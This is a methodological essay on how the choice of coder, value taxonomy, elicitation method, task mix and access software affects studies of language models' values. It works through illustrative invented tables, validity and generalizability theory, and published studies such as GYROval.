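Gemini assigns values far more freely than GPT-4o. Schwartz's scheme seems to miss more than a third of what people take from these stories when GPT-4o is the coder, but almost nothing when Gemini is. The unclassified rate therefore depends on both the scheme and the coder, and a study that reports this rate should name both.

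The two coders gave the same answer for 85.3% of the individual labels, but that overstates their agreement, since two coders who mostly answer "no" will often match by chance. Their rankings of the values were similar, with a correlation of 0.867. Both coders found that model morals express Schwartz's values more often than human ones do, although changing the coder shrank the gap in percentage points to about a seventh of its size. Both also found that models favour common values such as security and benevolence over rarer ones such as power.

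The remaining gap could be real. For example, one person's moral was that fate takes strange paths, which is a fair lesson from many novels but hard to place among Schwartz's ten values. However, the two coders, GPT-4o and Gemini, also wrote the model morals. If language models find values more easily in text that language models wrote, switching from one coder to the other wouldn't reveal it. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output, which may have made the rest less typical. They call for human annotation, which would settle the question better than a third model.

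A coder's bias towards its own model family distorts the measured effect of the taxonomy only if the bias differs between taxonomies. If a Claude coder overreports care in Claude's replies by five points under both, the difference between the taxonomies stays the same. But a Claude coder may well apply labels that Claude invented better than it applies Schwartz's. To test for this, researchers can code replies from two model families with a coder from each, under both taxonomies, and have people label a sample of every combination. If the taxonomy effect is 10 points with one coder and zero with the other, the human labels can show which coder is more accurate.

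## Varying all three factors in one study

Each test described so far changes one factor (the taxonomy, the elicitation method or the task mix) and keeps the other two fixed. It measures that factor's effect under one set of conditions, and the effect may differ under another. For example, re-coding free-text advice can't show how much the taxonomy matters when a model rates programming answers.

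A fully crossed design with two taxonomies, two elicitation methods and two tasks has a result for each of the eight combinations. Researchers need to collect only four sets of responses, one for each pairing of method and task, because they apply the taxonomy only when they label the responses. They can then label each set twice, once with each taxonomy.

### An outcome that exists under both taxonomies

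The outcome has to be the same quantity in every cell, because a share of labels for "clarity" can't be subtracted from an average benevolence score. A suitable outcome is the share of responses in which the coder picks a prosocial value as the most important one. Under Schwartz's ten values, benevolence and universalism could count as prosocial. Under a bottom-up scheme, researchers would list the categories that concern other people's welfare or fair treatment.

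The list itself can create an effect. If it includes "emotional support" but leaves out "user safety", the bottom-up share will be lower than with both. Researchers could ask several people who haven't seen the results to draw up their own lists, then check whether the conclusion holds for each list.

### Eight invented cells

These invented figures are the percentages of responses whose leading value is prosocial. In the rating columns, the "response" is the candidate reply that the model rates highest.

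| | Rating, advice | Rating, coding | Free answer, advice | Free answer, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | 70 | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| Bottom-up scheme | 62 | 42 | 45 | 15 |

The usual comparison in the literature resembles one between opposite corners of this design, where all three factors differ. If the questionnaire study gives 70 and the transcript study gives 15, a reader who attributes the gap to the taxonomy will attribute all 55 points to it.

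With all eight cells, researchers can measure each factor's effect four times, once for every combination of the other two.

| Factor changed | Advice, or rating for the task row | Coding, or free answer for the task row | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | 8 for ratings, 10 for free answers | 8 for ratings, 10 for free answers | 9 |
| Elicitation | 15 under Schwartz, 17 under bottom-up | 25 under Schwartz, 27 under bottom-up | 21 |
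| Task | 20 under both schemes | 30 under both schemes | 25 |

The taxonomy accounts for 9 of the 55 points, or about a sixth. Elicitation and task each account for more than twice as much.

The three average effects add up to 55 only because the interaction between elicitation and task is the same under both schemes. If the last bottom-up cell were 5 instead of 15, the corners would be 65 points apart, but the average effects would be 11.5, 23.5 and 27.5, which add up to 62.5. The other 2.5 points would come from the interaction among all three factors.

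### What changing one factor at a time would miss

Suppose a research group can't run the full design. It starts from the questionnaire corner (70) and changes each factor separately, finding effects of 8 points for taxonomy, 15 for elicitation and 20 for task, a total of 43. Another group starts from the transcript corner (15) and finds 10, 27 and 30, a total of 67. The difference between the two corners is 55 points, so the first total is 12 points too low and the second is 12 too high, even though both groups measured correctly.

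Most of the discrepancy comes from the interaction between elicitation and task. Moving from ratings to free answers lowers the prosocial share by 15 to 17 points in advice and by 25 to 27 in coding. A plausible explanation is that in a rating task, the candidates include a considerate reply whatever the subject, and the model can rate it highly. When the model writes its own answer, a question about a sick parent calls for concern for people, but a question about a slow database mostly doesn't.

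The average elicitation effect of 21 points therefore describes neither task well. The taxonomy effect varies much less between the two tasks in this example, so 9 points is a fair summary of it.

### Cells that are hard to fill

A coder can't relabel a questionnaire rating under a second taxonomy, but Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*. They wrote 140 moral statements and gave each a primary label from Schwartz's nineteen values. Where appropriate, they also tagged the statements with categories from Moral Foundations Theory and from Morality-as-Cooperation, which classifies moral rules by the cooperation problem they address. People and models then sorted the statements into nine columns by priority, with eight in the top column.

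Researchers could score one such sort under each of the three theories, for example by counting how many of the top eight statements concern other people's welfare. This would change the taxonomy while keeping the ranking the same. Zheng and colleagues use the extra tags to interpret their results, not to measure the effect of the taxonomy. Their statements also favour Schwartz's theory, because two experts checked that the set covered all of his values. A fair test would need some statements written to cover the bottom-up taxonomy.

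The rating cells for coding are still empty, since the usual value questionnaires contain no programming tasks. Researchers can fill them by having the model rate candidate replies to real requests, as STONIC did with dilemmas. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts customer records. One candidate contains only the function, another adds thorough tests, a third adds a warning that the records contain personal data, and a fourth adds encouragement for a beginner. The coder labels each candidate under both taxonomies, and the model rates the candidates without seeing the labels. To fill the free-answer cells, researchers give the model the same requests without the candidates.

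The choice of candidate replies affects the result. If one of four replies to every request is led by a prosocial value, a model that rates at random will favour a prosocial reply 25% of the time. This baseline can differ between taxonomies. If the coder labels 40% of the candidates as led by a prosocial value under Schwartz's scheme and 32% under the bottom-up one, random ratings would produce a taxonomy effect of 8 points, as large as the one in the invented rating cells. The taxonomy would have a real effect on the labels, but the 8 points would not be evidence about the model. A study should therefore report the baseline under each scheme.

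Rating a reply also differs from rating a description of a person. The substitute compares judging with writing, so it can't show how much of the published gap comes from self-description. Researchers could add Schwartz's portraits as a third elicitation method and show the missing cells as empty.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The crossed design measures how far an average moves. A separate question is whether "care" in ratings and "care" in written answers are the same characteristic. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a tool that psychologists use to examine this kind of question in tests of people.

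Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a trait-method unit, because a score depends on both the trait and the procedure for measuring it. In an older study of schoolchildren that they discuss, scores that shared a method correlated more strongly than scores that shared a trait. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test.

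To separate trait from method, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and publish all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske then look for four things:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
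4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods are involved.

For language models, values take the place of traits and models take the place of people. Here is an invented matrix for 60 models, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

| | Care, rated | Rigour, rated | Care, written | Rigour, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, rated | (0.90) | | | |
| Rigour, rated | 0.60 | (0.88) | | |
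| Care, written | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Rigour, written | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

Rated and written care correlate at 0.35, and rated and written rigour at 0.30. Both correlations are above zero and higher than the two that share neither value nor method (0.20 and 0.15). But rated care correlates much more strongly with rated rigour, at 0.60, perhaps because some models give high ratings to everything. A study that used only ratings would report reliable scores for both values and would not detect this possible bias. The fourth check needs at least three values, since two values have only one correlation between them.

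Whether such generosity is an error depends on the purpose of the study. It would be noise in a study of care but the main result in a study of flattery. Campbell and Fiske point out that one tester's unwanted response habit may be the trait another tester wants to measure.

Their paper also helps to interpret re-coding. They place reliability and validity on a continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Two codings of the same text by the same coder share almost everything except the category definitions. If care under Schwartz's scheme correlates at 0.9 with care under a bottom-up scheme, this is therefore closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. It shows that the categories overlap, but both codings could share the same mistake.

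Researchers have begun to use the matrix with language models. Contreras correlated his self-report traits with scores on a human personality questionnaire across his 25 models. Both instruments are self-reports, so a high correlation would again be closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. With only 25 models, correlations between unrelated measures also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

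*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports a larger test in which language models play users with assigned personalities. It applies the first three checks to six personality facets and three pairs of methods. In the main dataset, measures of the same facet agreed significantly in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests passed all three checks. In two other datasets, 75% and 63% passed all three. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that researchers have measured one particular trait, and the conclusions of studies of model values that report only this agreement may be too strong.

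### Generalizability theory

The matrix shows that method matters, but it doesn't divide the variation among several sources. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, do this for measurements that vary in several ways. Their example is a person's weight, which Nurse Thompson reads at 11:00 on the scales in Dr King's office. Another nurse, hour or set of scales would have been equally acceptable, so the reading is a sample from a universe of possible readings. The person's average over that universe is called the universe score, and each aspect of the measurement that can vary is called a facet.

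In a study of model values, the facets could be the request and the coder. If every coder labels every model's answer to every request, the variance of a single result splits into seven parts:

*V* = *V*(model) + *V*(request) + *V*(coder) + *V*(model × request) + *V*(model × coder) + *V*(request × coder) + *V*(rest)

*V*(request) is large if some requests draw prosocial answers from every model. *V*(model × request) is large if one model shows more care on some requests and another model on others. Researchers comparing models want only *V*(model). Variance from requests and coders doesn't affect the comparison if all the models share the same requests and coders, but variance from their interactions with the model does.

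Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, work through a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers spoke to each survivor, and two raters scored the anxiety in each interview. The estimated variances that matter for comparing survivors were 1.84 for survivors, 1.82 for survivor × interviewer, 0.27 for survivor × rater, and 1.58 for the rest. With *n* interviewers and *m* raters, the generalizability coefficient is

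1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82/*n* + 0.27/*m* + 1.58/(*nm*))

The coefficient is the share of the variance that comes from the differences being measured, so its maximum is 1. It is 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. The formula can also guide spending, since a second interviewer alone would raise the coefficient to 0.48, while a second rater alone would raise it only to 0.40. Similarly, in a study of models, if the model × request variance were large, extra requests would be a better use of money than extra coders.

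The interviewer and rater variances also count as error if the researcher wants an absolute figure, such as one model's share of prosocial answers, instead of a comparison. This is because a lenient rater raises everyone's score. Counting them lowers the coefficient for one interviewer and one rater in the survivor study from 0.33 to 0.29.

Taxonomy needs separate treatment because researchers choose it deliberately rather than at random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more requests, prompt wordings or repeated runs shrinks the errors from those sources, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method. The paper recommends reporting the results under other choices alongside the main estimate.

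A fixed taxonomy can also make a study look more dependable than it is. Gleser and colleagues show that when researchers fix a facet, its interaction with the person (here, the model) becomes part of the universe score. Suppose the variance is 4 for models, 4 for model × taxonomy and 2 for error. Researchers who use only Schwartz's scheme count the first two as wanted variance, so their coefficient is 8/10 = 0.8. A reader who wants the order of the models to hold under other taxonomies should count only the first, which gives 4/10 = 0.4. Researchers can't separate the first two variances without a second taxonomy.

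Estimates of these variances are unstable in samples of ordinary size, a problem Shavelson and Webb call the Achilles heel of the theory. With two taxonomies, the "variance between taxonomies" would be estimated from a single difference. It makes more sense to report that difference directly and estimate variances only for facets with many levels, such as requests.

### Counting requests and repeating the coding

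The number of responses can greatly exaggerate how much evidence a study has. Didenko and colleagues asked most of the models in *GYROval* each of 225 questions 30 times, which gives 6,750 answers per model. But at the low-randomness setting they used, the models nearly always repeated themselves. In a typical model, answers to the same question correlated at 0.985. The design effect, a standard formula from survey research, turns this into an effective sample size:

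6,750 / (1 + 0.985 × 29) ≈ 228

The 6,750 answers are thus worth about 228 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Averaging the runs for each request, then calculating uncertainty across requests, corrects this. More runs add little even when answers vary somewhat. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one run to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

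In the crossed design, each request appears in four cells, one for each combination of taxonomy and elicitation method, but it can't appear under both tasks. The study therefore compares taxonomies and elicitation methods on the same requests, but compares tasks on different ones, which is usually less precise.

In the example's free-answer cells, with 200 requests per task, the 30-point task difference under Schwartz's scheme has a standard error of about 5 points. The 10-point taxonomy difference in advice has a standard error of about 3 points if the schemes disagree on 20 replies in 100. Interactions are harder to measure. Moving from ratings to free answers lowers the result by 15 points in advice and 25 in coding. The 10-point difference between those effects has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the method changes the result for 35 requests in 100. Halving that standard error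 would take 800 requests per task.

The coding should also be repeated, with at least two different coders labeling every response under both schemes, because a second pass by the same coder shows only whether that coder is consistent. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts for several characteristics. For integrity, differences between the texts accounted for only 13% of the variance in the scores, and most of the variation was related to which model did the scoring.

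### A crossed design in practice

*GYROval* (Didenko and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest published example of a fully crossed study of model values, although it uses only one taxonomy and one elicitation method. It measures two dimensions from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists built from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative values. Each question describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action. A model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side.

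The questions cover every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight narrower values, or 224 in all. Twenty models answered them in English, and eleven also answered in Russian.

The scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. Across all models, the secular or emancipative option won 80% of the time when models judged someone else's behaviour, but 57% when they acted as agents for a user. By topic, the share ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family.

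The order of the models was steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between different roles, topics or languages.

| | Emancipative | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topics | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Languages | 0.90 | 0.79 |

All of these results are better than chance, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that the rankings hold. That is fair for the top and bottom of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, came first or second in every role on both dimensions. But models in the middle moved a lot, and T-lite went from 19th in one role to 4th in another. The roles also use different questions, so even perfectly stable models would reach only about 0.80 and 0.56. The results of 0.65 and 0.35 look better against those ceilings but still fall clearly short of them.

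Some of the stability could come from the order of the answer options. The option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 questions where an automatic check could identify it, and the order never changed in the main run. A model that tends to choose the second option would score high in every role, topic and language. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but their records don't include the pilot's sample or effect sizes. They also haven't yet run a generalizability analysis, which would show how much of the variation comes from differences between models and how much from interactions. The interactions are probably substantial, since changing the role moved DeepSeek v3.2 by 7 points on the emancipative dimension and GigaChat 2 Max by 46.

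In a comparison of taxonomies, the order of clearly separated models is more reliable than their scores. If one study reports 80% and another 57%, the difference could come entirely from the role in the prompts.

Didenko and colleagues also argue that scores from different value theories can't go on one scale. For instance, a position on Schwartz's self-direction has no direct equivalent on the line from sacred to secular. They are right that the units don't match and that a single ranking across theories would make little sense. But their argument is conceptual, and they don't test whether models that score high on one theory's categories also score high on another's. Zhang and colleagues converted World Values Survey answers into Schwartz scores for their 106 models, so they evidently consider some translation possible.

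The crossed design can work even if the argument is correct, because it needs only one outcome that both schemes can express.

### The software between the researcher and the model

The software used to reach a model can change its measured value profile, even when the model, prompt and taxonomy stay the same. Won, Jang and Kim reported this in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (July 2026). They gave nine models 18 two-option dilemmas, 40 times each. They tested the Claude models through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, then repeated the test through the API.

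Claude Opus 4.8's probability of choosing a given option changed by 31 percentage points on average, and its preferred option changed in four of the 18 dilemmas. For the other three Claude models, the probability changed by 17 to 26 points. For GPT-5.5, it changed by less than one point between the model's usual client and the API, but by 25 points through a third program.

Part of the shift comes from models that answer with the same letter whatever the options are. When researchers present each pair of options in both orders, a model that always answers "B" chooses each option half the time and appears neutral. Opus 4.8 appeared neutral through the command-line program largely because it wasn't responding to the content. It mostly gave the same letter in both orders for 61% of the dilemmas, compared with 39% through the API and 22% with extended reasoning switched on.

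Hidden instructions are another likely cause. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) intercepted what these programs send. By default, Anthropic's program added a 17,766-character software-engineering prompt and descriptions of 30 tools to each question, and OpenAI's Codex program added a 21,335-character agent prompt. Settings can shorten these additions but not remove them entirely.

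Won and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions by adding a typical agent prompt to their API requests. The prompt moved Opus by 17 points and Sonnet by 13. It also eliminated Opus's refusals to answer, which had occurred in 85 of 720 attempts without it. But it didn't reproduce the profile from the command-line program, so the exact cause of the 31 points remains unknown. Won and colleagues don't claim that the software changes a model's values, or that the API shows the true ones.

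A difference of 31 points is more than three times the taxonomy effect in the invented cells. If researchers collect ratings through an API and free answers through a chat product, the elicitation effect will include the effect of the software. The same problem may affect the published disagreement, since the Anthropic transcripts come from Claude.ai and questionnaire answers often don't.

### What a study must report

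Before researchers credit a difference to the taxonomy, they should report:

1. The outcome they compared, and the categories that counted towards it under each scheme, with confirmation that they chose both before coding.
2. The result in every cell, including the taxonomy effect for each task and elicitation method, and any cells they couldn't fill.
3. Proof that both schemes covered the same saved responses, with the same counting rule, a similar number of categories and the share of responses that fitted none.
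4. The results from at least two coders, their accuracy under each scheme against human labels, and how much the labels changed on a repeat pass.
5. The number of separate requests, with standard errors calculated across requests.
6. The task mix, and the overall result standardised to a stated mix.
7. The source of any candidate replies, and the share of them that counted towards the outcome under each scheme.
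8. The model version, access software, system prompt, reasoning setting, language and order of options, all identical on both sides of the comparison.
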